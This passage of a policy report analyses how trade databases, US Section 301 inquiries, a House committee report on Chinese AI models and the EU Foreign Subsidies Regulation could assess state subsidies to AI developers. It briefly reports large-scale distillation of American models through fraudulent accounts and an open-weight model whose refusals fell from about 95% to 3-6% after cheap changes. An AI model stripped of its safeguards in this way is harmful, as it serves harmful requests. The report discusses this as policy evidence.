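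It also does not isolate AI. The published list of strategic sectors has no separate category for AI, and the product customs codes describe goods, so a grant for training a model may not match any of them. To count AI subsidies, a researcher would have to search the descriptions of individual measures. The nearest official total that Aaronson gives is for US government investment in AI research and development, which grew from $2.45 billion in 2021 to an estimated $3.1 billion in 2024. A research budget leaves out cheap loans, guarantees and most tax relief.

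The database also provides some evidence of a subsidy race. In data from 2018, Evenett found that when the United States introduced a new subsidy, China followed with its own within a year in 81% of cases and the EU in 79%. If the first subsidy caused the others, this would be a strategic externality. But these governments adopt so many measures that one will often follow another by chance. Evenett says only that the sequence looks suspicious and needs more analysis. A stronger test would compare these rates with how often each government introduces subsidies when no rival has just done so.

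### What the OECD finds in company accounts

In June 2026 the OECD opened its MAGIC database to the public. In *Government subsidies in manufacturing sectors*, Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, had urged it to do so as soon as possible. MAGIC covers 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups from 2005 to 2024. For each group, OECD staff estimate grants, relief from corporate income tax, and borrowing at below-market rates.

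Subsidies from below-market borrowing take the most judgement to estimate. If a server maker owes $5 billion at 3% interest, and lenders would normally charge a company with its finances 5%, the subsidy is $100 million a year. As with the hypothetical guarantee, this estimate depends on a market rate that nobody can observe.

This method has the advantage of not depending on government disclosure. If a city gives a factory money and the factory's owner records it, the OECD can count it even if the city publishes nothing. OECD (2026) puts total subsidies in its 15 sectors at $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of company revenue. Over the whole period, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much support relative to revenue as firms in OECD countries. In semiconductors, the sector closest to AI, OECD figures show average support of just over 2% of revenue worldwide, compared with nearly 10%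 for Chinese firms in 2021 and 2022.

The OECD also links subsidies to about 22% of the market share that expanding firms gained over two decades, and to 60% of the share gained by Chinese firms. It found no significant gains in productivity or profitability. This is useful evidence of distortion, because firms that grow without becoming more productive may be displacing better ones. The evidence comes from manufacturing, though, and may not apply to AI while compute is scarce.

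Comparing subsidies with revenue can also mislead in a fast-growing industry. Semiconductor firms received more support in 2024 than the year before, but their sales rose 30%, so the ratio of support to sales fell slightly. An AI developer whose revenue tripled in a year could receive twice as much in subsidies as the year before and still appear less subsidised.

### Which AI developers the method could cover

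The OECD's MAGIC database covers some companies that make chips and network equipment, but none of its 15 sectors is AI software or cloud computing. The OECD could extend its method to AI developers that publish accounts.

| Developer | Accounts available | What the OECD could estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Annual accounts of listed companies | Support for the whole group, with little indication of how much went to AI |
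| MiniMax, Z.ai | Stock-market filings | Grants, income-tax relief and cheap loans, if the filings itemise them |
| Anthropic | Prospectus of October 2026 | The same, for the years the prospectus covers |
| OpenAI, DeepSeek | Privately held | Very little beyond what governments and lenders disclose |

Disclosure is improving in the United States, where a 2021 accounting rule requires companies to report government assistance in the notes to their accounts. In China it is getting worse, because many companies that used to list each grant now publish a single total under "other income". A reviewer could still see that a Chinese developer had received support, but not which city gave it or why.

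Even with good accounts, the method would miss much of the support that matters to AI developers. MAGIC counts relief from corporate income tax, which is worth little at first to a company with an $8 billion operating loss, as Anthropic had in 2025. It doesn't count exemptions from sales and property tax, which help a data centre even if its owner makes no profit. The OECD is still working out how to include shares that governments buy at too high a price, although technology companies raise more of their money from shares than heavy industry does.

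Subsidies for rented compute are another gap in the databases. If a government had guaranteed the debt in the Big Sky deal, the lower interest would appear in the accounts of the company that bought the chips. Anthropic's accounts would show, at most, a lower rent, and a reviewer would have to work out what the chips would have cost without the guarantee.

### Announced sums, counts and guarantees

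Announcements are a poor guide to what governments pay. Germany pledged nearly €10 billion towards an Intel chip factory at Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025. For AI, Global Trade Alert's *USD 20 billion joint venture to support Qatar's AI infrastructure* (2025) lists a venture between Brookfield and a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign fund as state aid in force from the day the partners announced it. The $20 billion includes whatever Brookfield, a private investor, contributes. Qatar's share confers a benefit only if its terms are more generous than a private investor would accept.

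Counting measures avoids this problem, but a count does not show how much each government spends. For January 2025 to late July 2026, Global Trade Alert's *GTA in Your AI Assistant* counts 574 subsidy measures in China, 354 in the United States and 255 in Italy, and ranks them under the heading "Who is spending the most".

The counts are not comparable between countries either. *Financial Grants* (Angeles and Risse, 2026) reports that 98.4% of the Chinese grants in the database are awards to individual firms, mostly found in stock-exchange filings. The American figure is 93.6%, and all of those awards exceed $10 million. In the EU, where governments notify whole schemes to the European Commission, only 18.8% are awards to individual firms. The database could therefore miss a large grant to an unlisted Chinese developer, and it would probably miss all the small Genesis awards.

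Adding up entries can double-count money because the database includes both programmes and the awards made under them. If one team won $12 million from the Genesis call and the award got its own entry, the sum of the two entries would include that $12 million twice. The overlap is substantial. Angeles and Risse trace at least 220 awards to three American laws.

Risse (2026), in *State Aid, Unspecified*, finds that for nearly one in five subsidy programmes since 2020, the government has not specified whether the money will come as a grant, a loan or something else. In China the figure is more than three-quarters, and provinces and cities run most of these programmes. In the EU it is under 5%, partly because the Commission confirms the form of support when it rules on a scheme that a government has notified for approval. Sometimes a government hasn't decided yet. Risse also thinks some may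 prefer to stay vague because it makes a legal challenge harder.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the form of support. A $10 billion grant is worth $10 billion to a developer, while the hypothetical guarantee on a $10 billion loan was worth $1.28 billion. A database that listed the guarantee at the full value of the loan would overstate the benefit almost eightfold. A database that tracked only government spending would normally miss the guarantee.

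Implicit guarantees are even harder to identify. If lenders believe that a government would rescue its leading AI developer, they will charge it less interest, even without a formal commitment. Global Trade Alert records only documented actions, so it would miss such a guarantee. The OECD's method could detect an unusually low interest rate, but it might count this as a subsidy when lenders were merely optimistic about AI.

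### Chinese computing vouchers

Local support for AI in China presents most of these difficulties. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) report in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that Beijing's city government commits 100 million yuan a year to subsidise compute for companies that work with large AI models, and that Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes. Beijing's commitment is about $14 million a year, or roughly three hours of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Compute vouchers could matter a great deal to a small start-up, but the Beijing programme's budget could not pay for a frontier model.

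The evidence is second-hand. Qian and colleagues cite another publication for Beijing's budget, and Aaronson took her figure of about seventeen cities from a *Financial Times* report of March 2024. To value the vouchers, a reviewer would need each city's notice, with its rules on who qualifies, what share of the bill the city pays and how much one firm can claim. Beijing's budget would support about 333 million yuan of computing if the city paid 30% of each bill, or 200 million if it paid 50%. Rates like these are often maximums, so many firms may receive less.

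Global Trade Alert picks up some local schemes quickly. Its entry *State aid to support the application of large-scale artificial intelligence models* (2026) covers rules that Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, adopted on 1 March 2026, and staff had updated the entry by 13 March. But they could only classify the instrument as "state aid, unspecified", so reviewers who find the entry still need to look for the district's notice.

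A voucher's face value is also a poor guide to who gains from it. In Qian and colleagues' theoretical model, one AI developer serves two competing firms that adapt its AI model with their own data. Compute subsidies in this setting benefit consumers only when the costs of computing and preparing data are fairly low. The Chinese cities offered their vouchers because computing costs were rising, which in the theoretical model makes consumers less likely to gain.

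### Sorting distorting policies from the rest

Neither database was designed to separate AI policies that distort trade from those that only support research. Aaronson attempts this in a 2025 study of how governments control two inputs, data and computing infrastructure. She asks what governments are doing to build up AI at home, whether any of it distorts trade or amounts to a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, and what follows if it does. She describes her cases as selective and incomplete, so they can't show what share of AI policies cause harm.

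She judges support schemes mainly by whether they exclude foreigners, as the EU's AI factories do. Japan opened its data-sharing schemes to foreign companies, so she has little objection to them. The EU's equivalents are nominally open to everyone but are meant for exchange among European organisations. She also accepts that a privacy law can distort trade by accident.

Exclusion is a sensible first check because officials can often answer it from the eligibility rules in an afternoon. The answer is less clear when eligibility depends on location. The American research computing pilot is for researchers in the United States, and Aaronson expects foreigners at American institutions to be welcome. If so, the pilot would be open to a Canadian working in Boston but not to an American working in Toronto.

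The criterion also misses some serious distortions. Suppose a government guaranteed $10 billion of debt for any company, domestic or foreign, that built a data centre on its territory. No nationality would be excluded, but a rival that built elsewhere would still face higher borrowing costs. Global Trade Alert's test would cover this guarantee, because it is based on whether the recipient gains an advantage over foreign competitors.

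A $50,000 computing grant reserved for local doctoral students would fail Aaronson's test even though it would harm almost nobody. Global Trade Alert's test doesn't measure size either, so a measure that gives a tiny advantage can still be rated "harmful". A reviewer could use both tests to find measures worth examining, but would need to estimate the benefit of each to decide which ones to investigate in depth.

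## United States inquiries into foreign state support for AI

Databases list support measures, but officials still have to decide whether a measure is unfair and what to do about it. American officials can do this without going to the WTO. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which runs the country's trade policy, can investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs. Congressional committees also hold inquiries. They can't impose tariffs, but they can question American companies and propose laws.

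### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR act against foreign government practices that hurt American commerce. USTR can open a case itself or in response to a petition from any interested person, such as a company or a trade union. It has 45 days to decide whether to open a case after receiving a petition. It must ask the foreign government for consultations, and it normally has 12 months to reach a decision. It then has 30 days to act, but can postpone this by up to 180 days. Tariffs lapse after four years unless an industry that benefits from them asks USTR to keep them.

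If the foreign government has not broken a trade agreement, USTR must find that its practice is "unreasonable" or discriminatory, and that it burdens or restricts US commerce. "Unreasonable" means little more than unfair. The act's examples of unreasonable practices include "export targeting", in which a government coordinates several kinds of help to make a chosen industry more competitive in exporting goods.

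A Section 301 case is much easier to win than a subsidy case at the WTO, where a complainant has to prove a financial contribution, a benefit, specificity and usually adverse effects. The U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) could treat state investment, cheap electricity and pressure on foreign companies as a single practice without putting a value on any of them, which helps when a government hides what it spends. But a Section 301 finding is weak evidence of how large a subsidy is, and USTR opens the case, judges it and chooses the penalty.

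Section 301 also covers services, and USTR can respond with fees or restrictions on a foreign country's services as well as tariffs on its goods. USTR could therefore act against a subsidised chatbot that customers use over the internet, to which countervailing duties do not apply. Such a response may break WTO rules. A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301 did so, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had already stopped functioning.

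### Findings on chips and factories

USTR opened an investigation of China's semiconductor industry in December 2024, focusing on older types of chips used in cars, appliances and many other products. A year later it found that China's drive to dominate the industry was unreasonable and burdened US commerce. It set a new tariff at zero for the first 18 months, with an increase due in June 2027. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of using tariffs to suppress Chinese industry.

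The second use was far broader. In November 2026, USTR (2026) determined that practices in 14 economies led to structural excess capacity in manufacturing, were unreasonable, and burdened or restricted US commerce. It published a report on each economy and proposed action in all 14 cases. The proposals are not final, and a hearing is due in January 2027.

The first finding is about chips and the second is about manufacturing, so neither covers AI models. Either could still affect AI developers through hardware prices. If USTR taxed servers from one of the 14 economies, American developers that import them would pay more, but a foreign developer using the same servers in its own country would not.

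USTR could open a case on AI models, but it would have trouble choosing a penalty. It could charge a fee when an American company buys access to a Chinese developer's model, but when the company downloads an open-weight model for free, there is no payment to charge a fee on. Two of the companies that Congress questioned this year use Chinese models and have not paid any Chinese developer.

### The House report on Chinese models

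Two committees of the House of Representatives opened a joint inquiry into Chinese AI models in April 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The committees published their 50-page report on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry focused on where the models came from, how developers trained them, whether they had copied American models, and how companies acquire the Chinese models. State support was not on that list, but it is part of one of the report's five findings.

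The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted cybersecurity executives and frontier AI developers. In describing their method, they list no Chinese developer among those they consulted. This matters for assessing subsidies because a customer such as Airbnb can explain why it chose a cheap model, but doesn't know what the model cost to make or who covered the losses.

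Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but this became public only when an outside developer recognised the underlying model.

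DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. These figures establish only that it spent at least $125,000 in total, which does not show heavy dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, and said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

To gauge usage across the country, the committees relied partly on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software to different AI models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren 2026) reports that in August 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens (small pieces of text), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could greatly understate Chinese models' popularity, because it omits companies that host a model themselves.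 It could also overstate their popularity, because it omits companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models' share of spending could also differ from their share of tokens. If closed models cost four times as much per token, open-weight models would account for only about 27% of the money.

The committees say that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones. This is a maximum, and differences in quality may explain a large part of it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, offers a fairer comparison of two models with the same score on a capability index. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, about four times as much.

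### Payments and inferences

The committees' main claim about subsidies is that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute, "while offering models at prices American developers struggle to match". The support and the low prices may both be real without one causing the other. Heavy losses don't prove a subsidy either, since Anthropic also made a heavy loss in 2025 and its investors were mostly private.

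The report's Annex B, "State Support for Chinese AI Developers", is about two pages long at most. It begins on page 47, as does an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military, and a classified annex starts on page 49. Two pages is enough space to list investors and programmes, but hardly enough to work out what each developer would have paid for capital or compute on the open market.

News reports and company records provide better evidence of payments. Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Zhipu raises $257 million in state-backed funding spree* describes three investments in Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in one month. A fund backed by the Chengdu government invested 300 million yuan, a state-owned group in Zhuhai invested 500 million, and a Hangzhou city fund took part in a round of 1 billion. Only the Chengdu and Zhuhai investments, which total 800 million yuan (about $111 million), clearly came from state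 investors, because others may have contributed to the Hangzhou round.

Any subsidy was smaller than the $111 million invested, because the investors received shares in return. If they paid 20% more than the shares were worth, the benefit would be about 133 million yuan ($18 million), and if they paid a fair price, it would be zero.

State ownership can be harder to see. WireScreen (2026), a company that sells data on Chinese firms, traced a combined 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies. None of them appears on the direct share register because they all invest through funds or partnerships. The largest holder, with 7.4%, is the national pension fund, which may be investing only for a return. An authority that checked only the register would miss the state's stake, but treating the whole 18.1% as a subsidy would be a worse mistake.

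Luong also says that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to 50%, and that the Chinese government subsidises customers' use of models that are already cheap.

| Kind of support | Documented | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in Zhipu | 800 million yuan from Chengdu and Zhuhai, and a Hangzhou fund's part in a larger round | Whether the terms were better than a private investor would have offered |
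| State holdings in Moonshot | 18.1%, through funds and partnerships | Whether the state bodies overpaid or influenced prices |
| Cheap electricity | Offers of up to 50% off in three regions | Which developers used it, and how much they saved |
| Subsidies for users | Government policy to reduce the cost of using models | How much governments paid, and any effect on prices abroad |

The committees have stronger evidence of intent. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and researchers at a state academy who describe cheap exports as a way to create lasting ties to Chinese technology. A plan to win foreign users could help USTR argue that a practice is unreasonable. But such a plan isn't evidence of a payment, and Luong considers it an open question whether China adopted openness as a strategy or because its developers were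 short of compute.

Her own evidence on the effect of state support is also weaker than it looks. The number of Chinese open models grew from 32 to 337 between 2022 and 2025, and she notes that this growth corresponds with state funding and policy support. American open models grew from 213 to 622 over the same period. The Chinese increase is far larger in percentage terms, but the United States added more models, 409 to China's 305. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 would also have led companies in both countries to build models whatever their governments did.

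### Why Chinese models are cheap

A developer's price has to cover the cost of running the model for customers and, over time, the cost of developing it. A subsidy could lower either cost, or let the developer sell at a loss for longer.

Cheap electricity can explain only a little of the gap in running costs. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost $4.7 billion a year on Epoch AI's figures, including $0.6 billion for electricity, even if everything in it lasted ten years, which is an optimistic assumption for chips. Halving the electricity bill would save about 6% of the total, and free electricity would save 13%. Chinese chips may need more power for the same work, which would raise these shares, but not nearly enough to explain a fourfold price difference. The data centres in the three regions that offered discounts were also only 20–30% in use, as Luong notes, so much of the cheap power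 may have had no benefit.

Subsidies for Chinese users don't explain the prices that Americans pay. They reduce what customers in China spend, and they give developers less reason to cut their own prices. Airbnb doesn't benefit from these subsidies, because it runs Qwen in the United States at American costs.

Open publication explains much more of the price difference. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can offer the model without paying for its development, and competition between these companies should push the price towards the cost of running it. A closed developer has no such competition for its own model, and charges enough to help pay for research and training. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. If less than a third of that compute went on serving customers, as in the first half of the year,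 the company earned more than $6 for every dollar it spent on serving them. A host with the same running costs and no development costs could charge a quarter of Anthropic's price and still make money without a subsidy.

This calculation works for a company that hosts someone else's model. It doesn't explain how Moonshot can afford to develop Kimi and then give it away. State investment may help, as may private investors who hope that Moonshot will make money later. A reviewer could examine running costs separately from development costs by comparing Moonshot's own price for Kimi with what American companies charge to run the same model. If the prices were about the same, subsidised running costs in China wouldn't be needed to explain Moonshot's price. If Moonshot charged much less, the reviewer would have a reason to look at its accounts.

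Efficiency is another part of the answer. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, described several Chinese techniques in testimony to the House select committee in April 2026. Many Chinese models use only some of their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, about 3%. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also reduced the compute and memory that a model needs to handle long documents. These methods make models cheaper to run, but they don't necessarily make Chinese models cheaper than American ones. Luong notes that using only some parameters for each token is now standard among leading models in both countries. Because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their designs, outsiders can't tell how much of the efficiency advantage remains.

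China's smaller supply of compute gives its developers a strong reason to economise. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI buildout at only 15–20% of American investment. Scarce compute would normally make a model more expensive. Low prices therefore suggest that the developers are efficient, selling at a loss, or both.

Competition within China also keeps prices down. Several developers offer models of similar quality, and Luong reports that Chinese customers are less willing than others to pay for software. *Full Stack* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, concludes that private technology companies have driven most of the growth of Chinese AI, though state support has made the industry more competitive. RAND also finds that some of the support has been wasteful, including the distribution of chips among companies.

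Competition and subsidy are difficult to separate, however. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes how the Chinese state has committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over the past eighteen months, and compares this with its earlier funding of solar panels and electric cars. If state money creates more developers than the market would support, and they undercut each other, the subsidy has caused low prices even though no official told a company what to charge. The benefit to each developer would be very hard to measure, because it would gain from its own funding and lose from its competitors' funding. Some of the state money may also have replaced foreign capital rather than added to the total. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018, but about 20% in 2023.

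The remaining explanation is copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. The committees cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models on a large scale. Mahmood (2026), who testified for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Chinese companies use such methods because they lack the capital markets, talent and chips to compete directly. This argument is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese developers can sell cheaply because the state gives them plenty of money.

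Copying can save a developer research costs and make a small model good enough to replace a larger one that costs more to run, but it isn't a subsidy unless a government provides or directs it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that American agencies assessed the Chinese government as "likely" aware of the copying campaigns. Awareness alone is not a financial contribution, so this evidence would better support a case about stolen technology than one about state support.

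Open publication and ordinary margins could explain the whole fourfold price gap. State support more plausibly explains how many Chinese developers exist and how long they can operate at a loss. The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai could test this if they show how much of each company's funding came from the state and on what terms.

### Critics and the proposed American response

Uren, writing for the national security publication Lawfare, finds the committees' section on security risks vague. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, and he replies that this is probably true of any AI system. His criticism is fair when applied to hidden flaws, but the committees also give a concrete example. According to Bot Mutiny, they cite an assessment of Zhipu's newest open-weight model in which its refusals of harmful requests fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%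 after changes that cost an estimated $4,400. This is a serious safety externality, but it comes from publishing the weights, and an American open-weight model could have the same weakness.

The dependence the committees warn about is mainly a risk with later versions of Chinese models, because a company that has already downloaded a model can generally keep using that version on the old terms. The committees point out that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If cheap models drove out the alternatives, Chinese developers could also charge more later, which competition lawyers would examine as predatory pricing. But DoorDash's answers suggest that many users could switch. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models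 because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Most of the 12 recommendations don't rely on trade law. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they would also stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models. These measures would work even when a model is free, and they wouldn't require the government to prove a subsidy first.

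The committees also propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public compute, shared testing facilities, lawful access to American frontier models for training, and federal purchases. Uren prefers this proposal to the others because he thinks existing American open-weight models are not as good as the Chinese ones. The programme would be a subsidy by the ordinary definition if developers got the compute for less than the market price, and it would be specific if only American developers qualified. China's support would then have had a strategic externality, by leading the United States to spend public money in response.

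The programme might also do little about the price gap. American developers could close much of it by publishing their weights, but they would give up the revenue that now funds their research. Public money would partly replace that revenue, and might have to for every new generation of models.

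## European Union reviews of foreign subsidies

The European Union's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2560 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), covers companies that take money from a foreign government and then sell services, buy a business or bid for a public contract in the EU. Countervailing duties don't help in these situations. The regulation has applied since July 2023, and only the European Commission can enforce it.

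The regulation defines a foreign subsidy much as the WTO's SCM Agreement defines a subsidy, but it covers services as well as goods, and its wording on specificity doesn't refer to the granting state's own territory. A Gulf state's cheap loan to a developer in another country could therefore qualify, even though the SCM Agreement might not cover it.

The recipient must be active in the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of certain provisions of Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* (2026), a company is active there if it sells goods or services in the EU, wherever it is based. A Chinese or American developer that sells a bank in Frankfurt access to a hosted model meets this condition. A developer that rents a data centre in Sweden to serve customers in Asia also meets it, because buying inputs in the EU counts too. A developer that only gave away an open-weight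 model would be a harder case, since the regulation applies to economic activities.

Trade law still mostly governs imported goods. The regulation bars the Commission from taking specific action against a subsidy where that would conflict with the SCM Agreement. European server makers that lose sales to subsidised imports would therefore normally ask for a countervailing duty.

### Three ways a case can start

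Companies must notify the Commission of large mergers and large public tenders in advance. The Commission can investigate anything else on its own initiative.

| Route | Threshold | Preliminary review | In-depth investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | The target, a merging company or the joint venture is established in the EU and has EU turnover of at least €500 million, and the parties received more than €50 million from non-EU states in three years | 25 working days | 90 working days, plus 15 if the parties offer commitments and up to 20 for other extensions |
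| Public tenders | The contract is worth at least €250 million, and the bidder and its main suppliers received at least €4 million from one non-EU state in three years | 20 working days, or 30 in justified cases | Decision within 110 working days of a complete notification, or 130 in exceptional cases |
| Own initiative | None | No fixed limit | 18 months, as a target |

The parties can't complete a merger while the Commission examines it, and a public authority can't award a contract to a bidder under in-depth investigation. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger or award can go ahead. When the Commission opens a case on its own initiative, business can continue as normal unless it orders interim measures.

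Financial contributions count toward the €50 million threshold whether or not they are subsidies. A government's purchase of services is a contribution even at the market price. A developer that sold €60 million of model access to the US government over three years would exceed the threshold without receiving any subsidy. This rule stops companies from avoiding review by deciding that their support conferred no benefit, but it also makes them collect a lot of irrelevant information.

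The merger route covers only lasting changes of control. The state bodies with small stakes in Moonshot probably wouldn't have control unless they acted together. New joint ventures can also avoid notification, because the turnover test applies to the venture and not its parents. If a sovereign fund and a developer set up a company to build a data centre in France, it would have no turnover until it found customers.

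After an in-depth investigation, the Commission can raise no objection or accept legally binding commitments from the company. If the commitments don't fully remove the distortion, it can prohibit the merger or the award of the contract. In own-initiative cases, it can impose remedies such as repayment, the sale of assets, limits on investment, or access for competitors to subsidised facilities. It can order companies to undo a completed merger, but an own-initiative review can't cancel a public contract that an authority has already awarded.

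### When a subsidy distorts competition

The Commission must show that the subsidy is liable to improve the company's competitive position in the EU and that it thereby actually or potentially harms competition there. The EU regulation lists five indicators for this: the subsidy's amount, its nature, the company's situation, the level and growth of the company's EU business, and the subsidy's purpose, conditions and use.

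A subsidy of no more than €4 million over three years is presumed "unlikely" to distort the market. Below a much lower ceiling, taken from the EU's rules on minor aid, the Commission must treat it as harmless. The regulation also names five kinds of subsidy as the most likely to cause distortion:

- support for a company that would probably go out of business without it, unless there is a sound restructuring plan to which the company contributes
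- a guarantee with no limit on its amount or duration
- export finance that breaks the OECD's arrangement on export credits
- a subsidy that directly facilitates a merger or acquisition
- a subsidy that enables a bidder to submit an unduly advantageous tender

The Commission doesn't have to assess the indicators in detail for these subsidies, although the company can still argue that its own case is harmless. The first kind could include support for an AI developer whose losses only state funds would cover.

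The January guidelines make the first condition easy to meet in frontier AI. A subsidy for research outside the EU improves a company's position in the EU if the company can use the resulting technology to provide services there. That would cover most support for training a frontier model, since developers generally sell the same model in many countries. A guarantee also qualifies if it covers the company's EU business.

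The Commission examines other support more closely. If a government paid for a data centre that served only Asian customers, for example, the Commission would ask whether the developer could spend the money it saved on its European business. The developer might be unable to do so if its European subsidiary had different shareholders, because the transfer would benefit them at the expense of investors elsewhere in the group. Internal rules against such transfers usually wouldn't be enough, because the company could change them. The Commission would not pursue the matter if the subsidy were insignificant next to the company's actual or potential EU business. According to the guidelines, however, the benefit can be larger than it appears in sectors that are new or have supply bottlenecks, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

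The second condition isn't demanding either. The effect on competition has to be appreciable, but it need not be serious or have happened yet, and the subsidy need not be its only cause. The European Commission considers how the subsidy might change the company's behaviour and then how that might hurt others. Its examples include selling at a loss, outbidding rivals for a takeover, and gaining a head start in a sector that needs new capacity. Another example, which fits the competition for AI chips, is a subsidised company whose growing demand makes an input scarcer or more expensive for its competitors.

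A low standard of proof is reasonable when governments hide what they pay, because the Commission may never learn the full amount. But it leaves a company with little to rely on if the Commission opens an in-depth investigation. Under the guidelines, evidence that no actual harm has occurred can't by itself disprove potential harm.

### Whether security and safety count

After finding a distortion, the Commission may apply a balancing test, weighing the subsidy's negative effects against its positive ones. Anyone can submit evidence of positive effects, but whoever claims them has to prove them. They must show that the benefits would have been smaller or absent without the subsidy, and analyze whether the distortion goes further than the benefits require. The Commission doesn't need to quantify either the positive or the negative effects. If the positive effects are greater, it closes the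 case. Otherwise, the positive effects may still lead to milder remedies.

A developer that wants to claim credit for a new model has to show that the subsidy led it to build something it otherwise wouldn't have. The Commission could use the same evidence to show that the subsidy changed the developer's behaviour at its rivals' expense.

Security can count as a positive effect of a foreign subsidy. The European Commission's examples of relevant policy objectives include innovation, energy security and "contribution to the Union's economic security or the Union defense policy". AI safety isn't among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and it includes fundamental rights and research that benefits the wider world. A foreign grant that paid a developer to test models for dangerous abilities and share the methods with European companies could plausibly count as having a positive effect.

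The negative side is narrower. It covers harm only "in terms of distortion in the internal market", so a threat to security or safety doesn't count on its own. It could count indirectly, because the guidelines recognise that a distortion can hurt consumers. If a subsidised model drove out a competitor that was harder to hack, the Commission could treat the loss of a safer product for the competitor's customers as part of the damage to competition. If criminals used the subsidised model to break into a hospital, the harm wouldn't count because it wouldn't result from weaker competition. The cost to another government that felt obliged to fund a rival developer wouldn't count either.

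A developer could therefore claim credit for helping Europe's defence, while the risk that someone steals its hacking tools would count only as a reason to doubt that claim. Keeping the test narrow makes some sense, because competition officials aren't experts on weapons or cyberattacks, and the regulation leaves EU governments free to protect their essential security interests. But those governments would have little control over a guarantee that another state gave to a developer abroad.

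Security concerns could also make it easier to let a subsidised bidder win a tender. The Commission considers whether the public authority has another source of supply, and the guidelines mention the case in which the subsidised bidder is the only one that poses no risk to security or public order.

Nobody yet knows how the test works in practice. Businesses welcomed it but thought it had limited practical relevance because there were no examples, according to the European Commission's first review of the regulation, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published on 14 July.

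### Calling in smaller deals

The Commission can demand notification of a merger or tender below the thresholds if it suspects that a party received foreign subsidies in the previous three years. It must act before the parties have fully completed the merger or the authority has signed the contract. It won't use this power if it can tell that the suspected subsidies total no more than €4 million.

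Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials consider whether the target's turnover understates its present or future importance, whether it owns critical infrastructure or innovative technology, and whether the deal is part of a pattern of purchases in one sector. They also consider earlier findings against the buyer. These criteria suit AI start-ups because a small laboratory can have valuable researchers and models long before it reaches €500 million in sales.

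Businesses complain that the power makes deals harder to plan. The complaint is reasonable, since even a small acquisition could face an unexpected review just before completion. So far the risk has been slight. The Commission had not called in any mergers by the time of the July review. It first used the equivalent power over tenders in November 2025, for two motorway contracts in Croatia. The bidder didn't provide the notification, and the contracting authority excluded it.

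### Three cases on guarantees, commitments and evidence

Emirates Telecommunications Group (e&), a telecoms operator from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to buy most of PPF Telecom, which runs networks in central and eastern Europe. The European Commission found that e& had an unlimited state guarantee and that the parties had also received grants and loans. It concluded that this support could distort competition after the merger. In September 2024 the Commission approved the deal after the parties promised to remove the guarantee and keep e&'s finances separate from PPF's EU business.

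An unlimited guarantee makes credit cheaper and can encourage a company's managers to take bigger risks, because they expect a rescue. The Commission dealt with both effects by having the parties end the guarantee, which avoids any dispute over what interest rate the company would have paid without it.

In the second case, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) bought Covestro, a German chemicals producer. ADNOC also had an unlimited state guarantee, and Covestro was to receive a capital increase. The Commission found distortions both in the contest to buy Covestro and in Covestro's business after the purchase. In November 2025 it accepted promises to remove the guarantee from ADNOC's articles of association and to license some of Covestro's patents to other companies.

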